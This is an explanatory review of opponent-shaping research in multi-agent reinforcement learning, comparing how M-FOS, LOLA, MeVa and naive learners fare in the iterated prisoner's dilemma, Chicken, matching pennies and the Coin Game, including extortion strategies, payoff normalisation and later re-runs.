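# What happens when meta-learned opponent shapers meet naive learners, gradient shapers and each other

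## The games, the learners and how to read the payoffs

Opponent shaping is a branch of multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An ordinary learner adapts to the other agents' current behavior. A shaper also accounts for the fact that the others are learning, and acts to steer their learning in a direction that benefits itself. The word "opponent" is a little misleading, since both sides can gain in most of the games researchers use, and "co-player" is a better fit.

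*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced opponent shaping and a method for it, LOLA. A LOLA agent predicts its co-player's next learning step and differentiates through it, which makes it a gradient shaper. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, an agent that learns from experience instead of using that derivative. It plays many series of games against a co-player that learns during each series, and training reinforces whatever raised the agent's total payoff over the series. M-FOS and its successors are meta-learned shapers.

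A shaper has an obvious advantage over a co-player that does not know it is being steered. The outcome is much harder to predict when it meets another shaper. Some experiments ended in steady cooperation and others in mutual defection, and much of the difference comes from how the agents were trained and paired.

### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

Nearly all of these experiments include the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each receives the reward R if both cooperate and the punishment P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives the temptation payoff T and the cooperator receives the sucker's payoff S. The game is a dilemma when T > R > P > S, and the condition 2R > T + S ensures that steady cooperation gives a higher average payoff than taking turns exploiting each other. Common values are T = 0, R = −1, P = −2 and S = −3. With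 these values, cooperating instead of defecting always lowers the player's own payoff by one point and raises the other player's by two.

In a single round, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Repetition changes this because a player can respond to a defection in later rounds. The infinitely repeated game has infinitely many Nash equilibria (pairs of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone), ranging from permanent defection to permanent cooperation. A learning method therefore has to find a good equilibrium among many bad ones.

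Most of the work on the repeated game uses memory-one policies, which choose each move based only on the previous round. Five probabilities describe such a policy: the chance of cooperating on the first move, and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that a player gains nothing from a longer memory against a memory-one strategy, because some memory-one strategy would have produced the same scores. But the theorem assumes that the co-player's strategy stays fixed, and a shaper may well need a longer memory to track how its co-player is learning.

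Tit-for-tat is the best-known memory-one policy. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the co-player's last move. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate forever and each earn R every round. A player who defects against tit-for-tat gets the temptation payoff once, and then has to cooperate in a round where tit-for-tat defects to restore mutual cooperation.

### Matching pennies, Chicken, Stag Hunt and the Coin Game

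In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. One player wins a point from the other when the coins match and loses a point when they differ. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random and average zero, so a player's average above zero measures how much it exploits the other.

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets a slightly higher payoff than if both swerve, but if both go straight, they crash. In Lu and colleagues' version, each player loses 100 points in a crash. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), each player gets 0 in a crash and 3 if both swerve.

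Stag Hunt is a game of trust. With Lee and colleagues' payoffs, two players who both hunt the stag get 4 each. A player who hunts a hare gets 3, and a player who hunts the stag alone gets 0. Cooperating, which means hunting the stag, is therefore already the best reply to a partner who cooperates.

The Coin Game puts the dilemma on a small grid, usually three squares by three, where a red and a blue player collect red and blue coins. Any coin earns its collector 1 point, but collecting a coin of the other player's colour takes 2 points from that player. Two players who take every coin they can average zero points. Players cooperate by going after coins of their own colour over many moves.

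### Naive learners, LOLA and the meta-game

A naive learner improves its own payoff by gradient steps and treats the co-player as a fixed part of the environment. Write θ¹ and θ² for the policy parameters of the two players, and V¹ and V² for their expected returns, with later rounds discounted by a factor γ (0.96 in much of this literature). Player 1's update is

θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ ∇₁V¹(θ¹, θ²)

where δ is the step size and ∇₁ the gradient with respect to θ¹.

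A short calculation shows why two naive learners usually end up defecting. Suppose the co-player cooperates with probability a after the learner cooperates and with probability b after it defects. With payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, cooperating loses the learner one point now and gains it 2γ(a − b) points next round, so it is worthwhile only if a − b exceeds about 0.52. Randomly initialised policies seldom react that strongly, so both learners drift towards defection, which further weakens any incentive to cooperate. In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round over 50 runs, almost exactly the −2 for mutual defection.

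Different papers use "naive learner" for different agents. In Lu and colleagues' matrix games, the naive learner follows the exact gradient. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023), it estimates its gradient from sampled play with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Step sizes also differ, so scores "against a naive learner" in two papers may not be against the same opponent.

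LOLA changes what the agent maximises. Player 1 no longer asks how well θ¹ does against θ² but how well it will do after player 2 has taken one naive step, Δθ² = η ∇₂V²(θ¹, θ²), with η the assumed step size. Expanding V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²) to first order and differentiating the co-player's step gives

θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ ∇₁V¹ + δη (∇₂V¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V²

The middle term is the naive update again. In the last term, ∇₂V¹ measures how player 1's return depends on player 2's policy, and the mixed derivative ∇₁∇₂V² measures how player 2's learning step depends on player 1's policy. Their product is player 1's influence on its own future return through what player 2 learns.

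Foerster and colleagues found that two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, close to full cooperation, and mostly played tit-for-tat. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent got −1.28 and the naive learner got −1.54. In the Coin Game, about 80% of the coins LOLA agents collected were their own colour, while naive learners took coins regardless of colour.

The formula requires the co-player's parameters, payoffs and learning rule, though an agent can estimate the parameters from observed moves with some loss of performance. The method also looks only one step ahead. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) examines an inconsistency that arises when two LOLA agents meet, because each wrongly takes the other for a naive learner. They cooperate anyway, and this went unexplained for some years until *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans,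 Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) traced it to the short look-ahead.

Meta-learned shapers avoid the derivative by treating the co-player's whole course of learning as a game in its own right. Lu and colleagues call this the meta-game. One move of the meta-game is one inner episode, that is, one complete play of the underlying game, after which the co-player updates its policy. Writing φ¹ₜ and φ²ₜ for the two players' policies in inner episode t, the parts are:

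- state: s̄ₜ = (φ¹ₜ₋₁, φ²ₜ₋₁), the policies both players used last time;
- action: āₜ = φ¹ₜ, the shaper's next policy, which it draws from a meta-policy π_θ(· | s̄ₜ);
- reward: r̄ₜ = Σₖ r¹ₖ(φ¹ₜ, φ²ₜ), the shaper's return over the K rounds of that inner episode.

Training looks for the meta-parameters θ that maximise the expected sum of r̄ₜ over a meta-episode, which is a series of 100 inner episodes in Lu and colleagues' matrix games and 16 in their Coin Game. A shaper can thus accept a loss in early episodes if what the co-player learns from it raises the shaper's reward later. Any general-purpose optimiser can be used for training. Lu and colleagues used PPO and a genetic algorithm, neither of which requires information about how the co-player learns.

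The state in this definition gives the shaper a lot of information. M-FOS observes the co-player's policy in the matrix games, but in the Coin Game it has only the record of play. Khan and colleagues merged the meta-policy and the inner policy into a single recurrent network, SHAPER, which acts on its own observations and carries its memory from one inner episode to the next.

In the meta-game, a naive co-player updates its parameters after every inner episode, whereas the shaper's θ changes only during training, between meta-episodes. After training, θ is frozen, but the shaper can still adapt. M-FOS can choose a different policy for each inner episode, and SHAPER can act on what it remembers.

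### Extortion

One recurring outcome of shaping has a precise definition that predates the field. Press and Dyson showed that a memory-one player X can force a linear relation between the two players' long-run average scores, s_X and s_Y, whatever Y does. The extortionate version is

s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P), with χ > 1

X's gain over mutual defection is always χ times Y's gain. The proof starts from the Markov chain that two memory-one policies generate over the four outcomes of a round. Any weighted sum of the two scores is then proportional to a determinant with one column that depends only on X's policy. X can make the determinant zero by choosing that column to match another, which fixes the relation between the scores.

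With χ = 3 and the payoffs 0, −1, −2 and −3, one policy that enforces the relation is to cooperate with probability 5/7 after the co-player cooperates and to defect after it defects. Against a co-player that cooperates every round, the extorter defects in two rounds out of seven on average. The extorter averages 5/7 × (−1) + 2/7 × 0 = −5/7, or about −0.71. The co-player averages 5/7 × (−1) + 2/7 × (−3) = −11/7, or about −1.57. Measured from the mutual-defection payoff of −2, their gains are 9/7 and 3/7, which gives the required ratio of three to one.

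The co-player scores less than it would under mutual cooperation, but full cooperation is still its best response, because each cooperative move loses it one point and gains it 10/7 of a point on average. A naive learner that follows its own payoff gradient will therefore tend towards full cooperation. Press and Dyson did not prove that it always gets there, but it did in all their numerical trials, including ten runs that they plotted for χ = 5.

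Setting χ = 1 in the same family gives tit-for-tat, which returns every favour. Raising χ lowers the probability of returning a favour towards one half, at which point the co-player gains nothing by cooperating. On this payoff scale, the extorter's score against a full cooperator approaches −0.5 in that limit, and the co-player's approaches −2. A shaper that scores above −0.5, or a co-player that scores below −2, therefore suggests something more than a fixed extortionate policy.

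Extortion depends on the other player giving in. If both players extort with factors above 1, both equations can hold only when both gains are zero, so both players get P. The same happens when an extorter meets tit-for-tat. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, a 2026 paper on evolving populations of strategies, recounts earlier findings that extortion is unstable in such populations. Extortion can succeed against people, however. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang and colleagues (2016) paired human subjects with computer strategies. In long sessions where subjects knew they faced a computer, extortion earned more than a generous strategy did, and more than half of the extorters finished above the mutual-cooperation score.

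Press and Dyson distinguished co-players that merely optimise from those that realise the extorter could change its policy. A co-player that realises this may refuse to cooperate, lowering both players' payoffs, in the hope of better terms. Two meta-learned shapers may be in that position, since each can adapt to the other's resistance.

### Three payoff scales

The literature states its prisoner's dilemma results in three different currencies. Foerster and colleagues, Lu and colleagues and Khan and colleagues use 0, −1, −2, −3. Meulemans and colleagues use 2, 1, 0, −1, which is the same game with two points added to every payoff. Lee and colleagues use 5, 3, 1, 0, the values traditional in game theory. A normalised payoff puts mutual defection at 0 and mutual cooperation at 1:

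normalised payoff = (payoff − P) / (R − P)

This means adding 2 to scores on the first scale, leaving scores on the second unchanged, and subtracting 1 from scores on the third, then halving the result.

| Scale (T/R/P/S) | Conversion | Temptation, normalised | Sucker's payoff, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0/−1/−2/−3 | add 2 | 2 | −1 |
| 2/1/0/−1 | none | 2 | −1 |
| 5/3/1/0 | subtract 1, halve | 2 | −0.5 |

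Two results for M-FOS against a naive learner look unrelated in raw payoffs but are close once rescaled so that mutual defection is 0 and mutual cooperation is 1. Lu and colleagues reported −0.51 for M-FOS and −2.14 for the naive learner, which become 1.49 and −0.14. In 2026, Lee and colleagues measured 3.88 and 1.08, which become 1.44 and 0.04.

The games still differ after conversion. The temptation payoff is 2 on all three scales, but the sucker's payoff is −0.5 on 5/3/1/0 and −1 on the other two. Players who take turns exploiting each other therefore average 0.75 on 5/3/1/0 instead of 0.5. Extortion scores differ too. With χ = 3 against a full cooperator, the extortioner scores 1.29 and the cooperator 0.43 on the first two scales, compared with 1.36 and 0.45 on 5/3/1/0. A gap of a few hundredths between papers on different scales may therefore come from the payoffs alone.

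On the first two scales, though not on 5/3/1/0, we can also calculate from the payoffs how often each side cooperated. Cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the co-player's by 2, so a player's cooperation rate is its own normalised payoff plus twice the co-player's, all divided by three. The LOLA agent that scored −1.28 against a naive learner's −1.54 has a normalised payoff of 0.72 to the learner's 0.46, so it cooperated in about 55% of rounds and the naive learner in about 63%. These rates weight early rounds more heavily because of the discount.

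Some papers use "normalised" differently. Foerster and colleagues multiply the discounted return by 1 − γ, which gives an average per round on the original scale. Lee and colleagues rescale each game so that the best entrant in their tournament gets 1 and the worst gets 0, so a score of 0 is not defined by mutual defection. Coin Game scores are reported per step, per episode or summed over a meta-episode, so readers need to check the units before comparing scores.

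### Three ways to pair the agents

A table entry that reads "shaper against co-player" can come from quite different experiments.

In head-to-head training, the shaper trains against the same kind of co-player it is later scored against. Lu and colleagues obtained their main results this way, training one M-FOS agent against naive learners and a separate one against LOLA. The co-player in the scored run usually starts from a new random policy, but it uses the learning rule the shaper trained against. The score therefore shows how far an agent can exploit a learning rule after extensive training against it. It doesn't show that a single agent could do the same to every learner in the table.

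Meta-self-play trains two shapers against each other, so both meta-policies change during training. The result shows where joint training settles, which can depend heavily on the starting point and on the other agents in the training population. Lu and colleagues began with naive learners as partners and gradually replaced them with the other shaper. Meulemans and colleagues kept both kinds of partner throughout, training against what is known as a mixed pool. Two shapers that cooperate after such training have had ample chance to adjust to each other.

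In cross-play, experimenters train each shaper separately and freeze its parameters before pairing them, so the shapers have no chance to train against each other. Khan and colleagues did this with shapers trained only against naive learners, and Lee and colleagues ran a whole tournament this way. A shaper whose past co-players all gave in to pressure may now meet one that doesn't, and it can adjust only through its memory or its meta-policy.

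A single table can mix these designs. In the tournament run by Lee and colleagues, the M-FOS agents had trained against naive learners, so their score against the naive learner is a head-to-head result, while their scores against the other shapers are cross-play. Lee and colleagues also trained a version of M-FOS by meta-self-play and listed it separately. "M-FOS against M-FOS" can therefore mean two agents that learned to play each other, or two that learned to exploit naive learners and had never met a shaper.

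## M-FOS against naive learners and LOLA

Lu and colleagues tested M-FOS in 2022 against naive learners, LOLA and their own baseline, M-MAML. The scores below are head-to-head results, with a separate M-FOS agent trained for each pairing. Two other groups, one in 2023 and one in 2026, repeated parts of the experiment. Most of the scores held up, but whether M-FOS dominates LOLA depends heavily on how the experimenters trained it.

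### How the matches worked

The prisoner's dilemma matches used payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3 and memory-one policies. Each meta-episode of 100 inner episodes began with two random policies. Lu and colleagues calculated each player's expected payoff exactly from the two policies instead of simulating individual rounds, and then both players updated.

The naive learner and LOLA each updated their policy one gradient step at a time. M-FOS instead fed ten numbers, five from each player's last policy, into a small neural network that output its next policy. The new policy didn't have to be close to the old one, so M-FOS could always reciprocate cooperation in one inner episode and defect throughout the next.

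M-MAML learns a good starting policy and then updates like a naive learner. Lu and colleagues built it as a stand-in for Meta-MAPG, an earlier method that scaled to only seven updates instead of 100. The starting policy M-MAML learned was usually close to tit-for-tat.

Lu and colleagues trained the M-FOS network with two different optimisers. PPO runs batches of meta-episodes and adjusts the network's weights in small steps, making choices that led to higher totals more likely. The genetic algorithm tests 2,048 networks per generation, keeps the best one and fills the next generation with randomly altered copies of it. They ran each experiment ten times. The main results table gives the better optimiser's result for each pairing, and an appendix gives both.

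M-FOS trains for far longer than its co-players. When Lee and colleagues repeated the PPO experiments in 2026, they trained each agent for 1,024 updates of 4,096 meta-episodes each, or about 4.2 million meta-episodes against one kind of co-player. The naive learner and LOLA have nothing to train in advance, so they start from a random policy and learn only during the 100 updates of the scored meta-episode.

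### Results in the prisoner's dilemma

The table separates the two optimisers. The scores are averages per round, and the cooperation rates follow from the scores and the payoffs.

| Agent | Co-player | Agent's score | Co-player's score | Agent cooperates | Co-player cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS (PPO) | Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 | 40% | 95% |
| M-FOS (genetic) | Naive learner | −0.745 | −1.69 | 63% | 94% |
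| M-FOS (PPO) | LOLA | −1.03 | −1.02 | 98% | 97% |
| M-FOS (genetic) | LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 | 36% | 82% |
| M-FOS (PPO) | M-MAML | −0.84 | −1.52 | 71% | 93% |
| M-FOS (genetic) | M-MAML | −0.67 | −1.86 | 54% | 93% |
| LOLA | Naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 | 55% | 63% |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 | 91% | 91% |
| M-MAML | Naive learner | −1.25 | −1.28 | 73% | 74% |
| M-MAML | LOLA | −1.15 | −1.04 | 92% | 89% |
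| Naive learner | Naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 | 2% | 2% |

The paper's main results table gives the PPO result against the naive learner and the genetic algorithm's results against LOLA and M-MAML. The baselines are sound, because LOLA's scores against a naive learner are within 0.02 of those Foerster and colleagues published five years earlier.

### Exploiting the naive learner

M-FOS did much better than LOLA against the naive learner, even though LOLA could differentiate through the learner's exact update rule and M-FOS had no information about it. Lu and colleagues suspected that LOLA did worse because of its one-step horizon.

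In their plots of a single meta-episode, M-FOS first played tit-for-tat, which turned the learner's gradient towards cooperation. Once the learner was cooperating often enough, M-FOS began alternating between an extortion-like policy and outright defection, and the learner's policy oscillated in response.

The switching explains how the learner could end up with less than −2. Any player can secure at least −2 by defecting in every round, so even the harshest fixed policy cannot push a player below that level if the player responds optimally. The naive learner responds too slowly:

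1. While M-FOS extorts, cooperating still pays, and the learner keeps moving towards full cooperation.
2. M-FOS then defects for an inner episode. The learner is still using the policy it learned under extortion, so it gets −3 in most rounds while M-FOS gets 0.
3. The learner updates towards defection, but one gradient step does not take it all the way.
4. M-FOS goes back to extorting before the learner has stopped cooperating, and the learner's gradient points towards cooperation again.

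Roughly these averages would result if the learner always cooperated and M-FOS extorted with χ = 3 in six of every ten inner episodes and defected in the other four. The extortion episodes give M-FOS −0.71 and the learner −1.57, and the defection episodes give them 0 and −3. M-FOS then averages −0.43 and the learner −2.14. The learner's average matches the published one. M-FOS's is slightly higher than the published −0.51, as expected, since the real learner starts from a random policy and cooperates in only about 95% of rounds.

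The way the learner represents its policy probably helps M-FOS too. Each of its probabilities p is a logistic function of a parameter, so the gradient for that parameter contains the factor p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but less than 0.05 when p is 0.95. A learner that almost always cooperates will therefore react weakly to the first episode of defection.

The genetic algorithm produced agents that exploited the learner less. They got the learner to cooperate just as often (94% of rounds), but they cooperated in 63% of rounds themselves, compared with 40% for the PPO agents. Relative to mutual defection, the agents gained 1.255 and the learner gained 0.31, a ratio of about four to one. A fixed extortionate policy with χ = 4 would give almost the same result, so the agents could have reached these scores without the switching that the PPO agents learned.

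Both later groups confirmed the PPO result. Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville (2023), in *Meta-Value Learning*, trained 30 models with the original code and settings because their first numbers had differed from the published ones. M-FOS averaged −0.56 and the naive learner −2.02, with standard errors of 0.03 and 0.06. Lee and colleagues trained two models and got −0.476 and −0.474 for M-FOS, against −2.174 and −2.176 for the learner. In all three experiments the learner cooperated in about 95% of rounds, while M-FOS's cooperation rate ranged from 39% in the 2026 re-run to 47% in the 2023 one. The evidence that M-FOS exploits the learner is stronger than the evidence that the learner scores below −2, since the learner's average over the 30 models is within one standard error of −2.

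Abrupt switching accounts for only a small part of M-FOS's score. Cooijmans and colleagues also introduced MeVa, a shaper that changes its policy gradually. It learns to predict the long-run value of any pair of policies and then follows the gradient of that prediction. Against the naive learner, MeVa scored −0.55, about the same as M-FOS in that study, while the learner scored −2.00. MeVa settled on extortion almost immediately, then demanded more as the learner gave in.

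### A co-player that sees the next policy

Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS against a look-ahead best responder to separate extortion from the exploitation of slow learning. Before the inner episode begins, this co-player takes a thousand gradient steps towards the best reply to the policy M-FOS is about to play. M-FOS gains nothing by switching to defection, because the responder would adapt to the switch before the episode and defect as well.

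M-FOS still scored −0.71. When the researchers plotted the two players' payoffs against the M-FOS policy, the points lay close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS, a pattern characteristic of the extortionate strategies that Press and Dyson described. The policy answers defection with defection and usually answers cooperation with cooperation. Its score also matches that of an extorter with χ = 3 against a full cooperator.

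The player with more information does worse because a responder that always plays the best reply cannot punish an unfair offer. M-FOS in effect commits to a strategy first, and the responder's best reply is to cooperate. M-FOS could in theory have earned more, about −0.52, by returning only slightly more than 52% of favours, which is still enough to keep cooperation the best reply. Close to that limit, however, the responder gains very little by cooperating, and a thousand gradient steps may not be enough for it to learn to do so.

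Lu and colleagues believed M-FOS was the first learning algorithm to discover this kind of extortion. Nobody had built the strategy in, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems surprised the people working with them, includes it. Meulemans and colleagues later found the same kind of extortion with a different kind of shaper. They fitted Press and Dyson's formula to the policies their agents had learned against naive learners. The formula approximated these policies well but could not approximate random ones.

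The exploitation comes from what M-FOS maximises. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, an article from the M-FOS research group, describes a variant that maximises the average payoff of both players and led every co-player the group tested to full mutual cooperation. The article also says that people often respond to extortion by hurting themselves to hurt the extorter, which may push the extorter towards fairer terms. The group did not see naive learners, LOLA or M-MAML retaliate in this way.

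### LOLA and the choice of optimiser

M-FOS's result against LOLA attracted particular attention because LOLA had looked hard to exploit. Foerster and colleagues had found that a second-order version of LOLA, which differentiates through the co-player's LOLA update, gained nothing over ordinary LOLA. They concluded that two LOLA agents were in a stable equilibrium, at least among learning rules that follow local gradients. Lu and colleagues later reported scores of −0.73 for M-FOS and −2.09 for LOLA, and described M-FOS as the first learning algorithm to exploit the LOLA update.

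Those scores come from the genetic algorithm. When PPO trained M-FOS against LOLA, M-FOS scored −1.03 and LOLA −1.02, which means both cooperated in nearly every round. The game, the co-player and the aim of training were the same in both cases, but switching from PPO to the genetic algorithm reduced cooperation to about 36% of rounds for M-FOS and about 82% for LOLA.

The 2023 re-run makes it unlikely that PPO's result was just bad luck. Across the 30 models of Cooijmans and colleagues, M-FOS and LOLA both averaged −1.02, with standard errors that round to zero. If even one model had reached −0.73, the standard error would have been about 0.01. Cooijmans and colleagues say M-FOS uses policy gradients, so they presumably trained it with PPO, as Lee and colleagues did. Neither re-run tested the genetic algorithm, so its result against LOLA still rests on the original ten runs.

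PPO probably missed the exploit because cooperation with LOLA is a local optimum. LOLA tends towards tit-for-tat, so an agent that cooperates a little less soon earns less, and an optimiser that takes small steps will return to cooperation. The genetic algorithm makes large random changes to the network and can reach a very different strategy directly. The results for MeVa, which also moves in small steps, fit this explanation: it scored −1.15 against LOLA's −1.03, slightly worse than another LOLA agent would have done. Foerster and colleagues' original claim still stands because it was about local gradient methods, whereas M-FOS can jump to any policy.

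Whether it was reasonable to report the better of the two optimisers depends on the claim. One successful search is enough to show that LOLA has an exploitable weakness and that an algorithm without access to LOLA's update rule can find it, even if a second optimiser fails to. The best attack is also the relevant one when judging the security of a learning rule.

This practice of reporting the better of two optimisers' results is much harder to defend for the broader claim that M-FOS "vastly outperforms all other learning methods" in the prisoner's dilemma, because the naive learner and LOLA got only one result per pairing. More importantly, neither optimiser produced all the headline results. Lu and colleagues wrote that M-FOS beat the mutual-cooperation score of −1 against every co-player except itself, but with PPO it fell just short against LOLA. They also wrote that both the naive learner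 and LOLA did worse against M-FOS than they would have under mutual defection. With PPO this was true only of the naive learner, and with the genetic algorithm it was true only of LOLA.

Later accounts tend to omit this detail. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a survey of the risks from interacting AI agents, repeats that M-FOS earned more than mutual cooperation against all opponents. The Cooperative AI Foundation article makes the same claim and adds that M-FOS shows naive learning and LOLA to be unsafe for real-world use. The evidence for naive learning is strong, since M-FOS exploited naive learners with both optimisers and two other groups confirmed the PPO result, but for LOLA the warning depends on which optimiser an attacker uses.

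M-FOS beat M-MAML with both optimisers. This is less surprising, because M-MAML is a naive learner once the match has started. Its tit-for-tat opening gives it a good start, and it cooperated in about 93% of rounds whichever optimiser had trained M-FOS. The M-FOS agents trained with the genetic algorithm cooperated less often in return than those trained with the other optimiser.

### Chicken and the value of moving first

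In Lu and colleagues' version of Chicken, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 1 and the other gets −1. Both get 0 if both swerve and −100 if they crash. The naive learner almost always gave way to M-FOS, which scored 0.97 to the learner's −1.03. LOLA did nearly as well against the naive learner, scoring 0.94 to its −0.97.

M-FOS lost to LOLA in this game, scoring −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87, and its score was the same with both optimisers. M-FOS normally starts a match with a random policy, as its co-players do, and can only choose a policy from the second inner episode onwards. LOLA also updates after the first episode, and against most random policies its first update makes it go straight with high probability. So by the time M-FOS can choose a policy, LOLA is usually committed to going straight, and the best M-FOS can do is swerve and accept −1.

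Lu and colleagues then let M-FOS learn its opening policy as well, and the result reversed, with M-FOS scoring 0.5 and LOLA −1.5. The two players' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome except a crash, where they add up to −200. Since the scores add up to −1, about one round in 200 ended in a crash, which lowered each player's average score per round by about half a point. In practically all the other rounds, M-FOS went straight and LOLA swerved. That crash rate is equivalent to half an inner episode out of 100, which would fit a short standoff at the start before LOLA gave way.

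M-MAML's results support the same explanation. It chooses its own opening policy, and it lost to LOLA by −0.42 to 0.40, a better result than M-FOS got with a random opening. Wasting an inner episode hurts M-FOS less in the prisoner's dilemma, where it can still lead its co-player towards cooperation later, than in Chicken, where the first player to commit gets most of the benefit.

LOLA's aggression leads to very poor scores when it plays itself. Two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 each, which means they crashed in about 86% of rounds. Each updates as if the other will learn to swerve, and neither does. Lu and colleagues took this as a sign that LOLA keeps going straight whatever the other driver does. If so, M-FOS's success with a learned opening is harder to explain, since LOLA did swerve in that match.

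Cooijmans and colleagues' results suggest that how heavily two LOLA agents lose in Chicken depends on the step size. In their re-run, M-FOS with a random opening lost to LOLA by −1.16 to 0.79, close to the original result. For matches without M-FOS, they cut the step size to a twenty-fifth of its original value because the payoffs in Chicken are so large. Two LOLA agents then averaged only −1.64, which means they crashed in fewer than one round in 50. LOLA also gained less from naive learners, scoring 0.38 to their −0.40. The original LOLA agents probably switched to going straight in a single large update, after which the gradient was too weak to bring them back.

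In Lee and colleagues' milder version of Chicken, when one driver goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 4 points and the second gets 1. M-FOS beat the naive learner in all five training runs, averaging 3.94 points to the learner's 0.99, almost exactly what they would get if M-FOS always went straight and the learner always swerved.

### Matching pennies

Matching pennies is the cleanest test of whether a shaper can exploit its co-player's learning process. The game is zero-sum, so extortion is impossible because the shaper has nothing to offer a co-player in return for giving in. A fixed policy cannot keep winning either, because a learner will eventually find a reply that at least breaks even. A shaper can only keep winning by changing its policy faster than its co-player can adapt.

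M-FOS averaged 0.20 per round against the naive learner and 0.19 against LOLA, which means it won about 60% of rounds. It kept the naive learner moving in a cycle. As the learner shifted towards heads or tails to counter M-FOS's last policy, M-FOS switched to one that beat the learner's new policy. LOLA gradually settled on random play against the naive learner and earned nothing. Agents trained with the genetic algorithm did worse than those trained with PPO this time, averaging 0.13 against the naive learner and 0.10 against LOLA, so neither optimiser was consistently better.

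Cooijmans and colleagues reproduced the scores of 0.20 and 0.19 exactly. Lee and colleagues at first got only 0.134, using the PPO learning rate of 0.0002 listed in the M-FOS paper. They then found that the original script for training against the naive learner used a rate ten times higher, which gave them 0.194. The published score is therefore correct, but someone who followed the paper without checking the code would have got a score about a third lower.

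M-MAML's scores in matching pennies are not reliable. The two roles call for opposite policies, but Cooijmans and colleagues found that Lu and colleagues had trained M-MAML for one role and used it in both. The better a policy does in the role it was trained for, the worse it does in the other. This undermines M-FOS's reported win over M-MAML by 0.22. When Cooijmans and colleagues trained M-MAML separately for each role, it won 0.10 per round from the naive learner, compared with 0.01 in the original table. They called the original M-MAML results meaningless without limiting the remark to matching pennies, but they also say that a policy can safely switch roles in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, where both players have the same payoffs.

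### The Coin Game

In the Coin Game, the players' policies are neural networks with far too many parameters for M-FOS to read or output directly, so Lu and colleagues gave it a different design. After each inner episode, a recurrent network reads the record of play and produces a short vector that steers a second network, which chooses the moves. M-FOS plays a naive learner that uses PPO for 16 inner episodes of 16 steps each. Lu and colleagues left LOLA out because earlier work had found that a sample-based version of it made little progress even in a simplified, fully cooperative Coin Game.

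Over a meta-episode, M-FOS scored 44.26 and the PPO learner scored −24.62, whereas two PPO learners playing against each other scored 4.25 each. The learner increasingly collected coins of its own colour as the meta-episode went on, so M-FOS taught it to cooperate but did not fully reciprocate.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes this as guiding the learner towards "socially optimal cooperation", which is too generous. A coin adds one point to the players' combined score if its owner collects it and takes one point away if the other player does. M-FOS and the learner had a combined score of 19.64, which is higher than the 8.50 for two PPO learners but only about half the 41.12 for two M-FOS agents that had trained together. The learner also did worse than it would have with another PPO learner.

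Lee and colleagues' 2026 re-run of the original code, with three random seeds, gave a more lopsided result. A seed passed if M-FOS scored at least 33.2 and the learner scored −18.5 or lower, and two of the three did. M-FOS scored 70.89 and the learner −75.00, both well beyond the published scores, and Lee and colleagues flagged M-FOS as stronger than in its own paper. In their own version of the game, in which players can also stay where they are, three M-FOS agents scored higher still, with 113.55, 105.21 and 75.94.

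The stronger M-FOS was also worse for the pair. Its combined score with the learner was −4.11, which means the players took slightly more of each other's coins than their own. In the original experiment, M-FOS gained partly by getting the learner to leave M-FOS's coins alone, which raised the combined score. In the re-run, the pair scored less in total than two PPO learners would have, and M-FOS's whole advantage came at the learner's expense.

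## Two shapers trained together

A naive learner or a LOLA agent keeps the same learning rule throughout M-FOS's training, whereas a second M-FOS agent changes how it responds to its partner as it trains. In 2022 Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS agents in pairs and reported cooperative scores in the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and the Coin Game. Two later groups reproduced the prisoner's dilemma result almost exactly, but the Coin Game result was much less reliable. In Chicken, one agent probably dominated the other in many pairs, which the average score does not show.

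### Avoiding the infinite regress

Gradient shapers face a logical problem when they meet each other, because each LOLA agent wrongly assumes the other is a naive learner. Second-order LOLA corrects that mistake, but its prediction is wrong again if the co-player also uses second-order LOLA. However many levels the agents add, each one correctly predicts only a co-player one level below itself. Cooijmans and colleagues point out that LOLA also ignores the step the agent itself is about to take when it predicts the co-player's next step.

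M-FOS needs no derivative of the co-player's learning, so no such chain of predictions arises. Two M-FOS agents play an ordinary two-player game in which each move is a whole policy for the next inner episode, and any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can train both.

This stops the regress at one level but does not resolve it. An M-FOS agent can account for changes in its partner's policy between the inner episodes of a meta-episode, but not for changes in its partner's meta-parameters θ between meta-episodes. Each agent treats the other's meta-policy as a fixed part of the environment, just as a naive learner treats its co-player's policy, so two M-FOS agents in training are naive learners one level up. The Cooperative AI Foundation article suggests that someone could train a "Meta-M-FOS" against M-FOS agents as they learn, and that it might exploit them.

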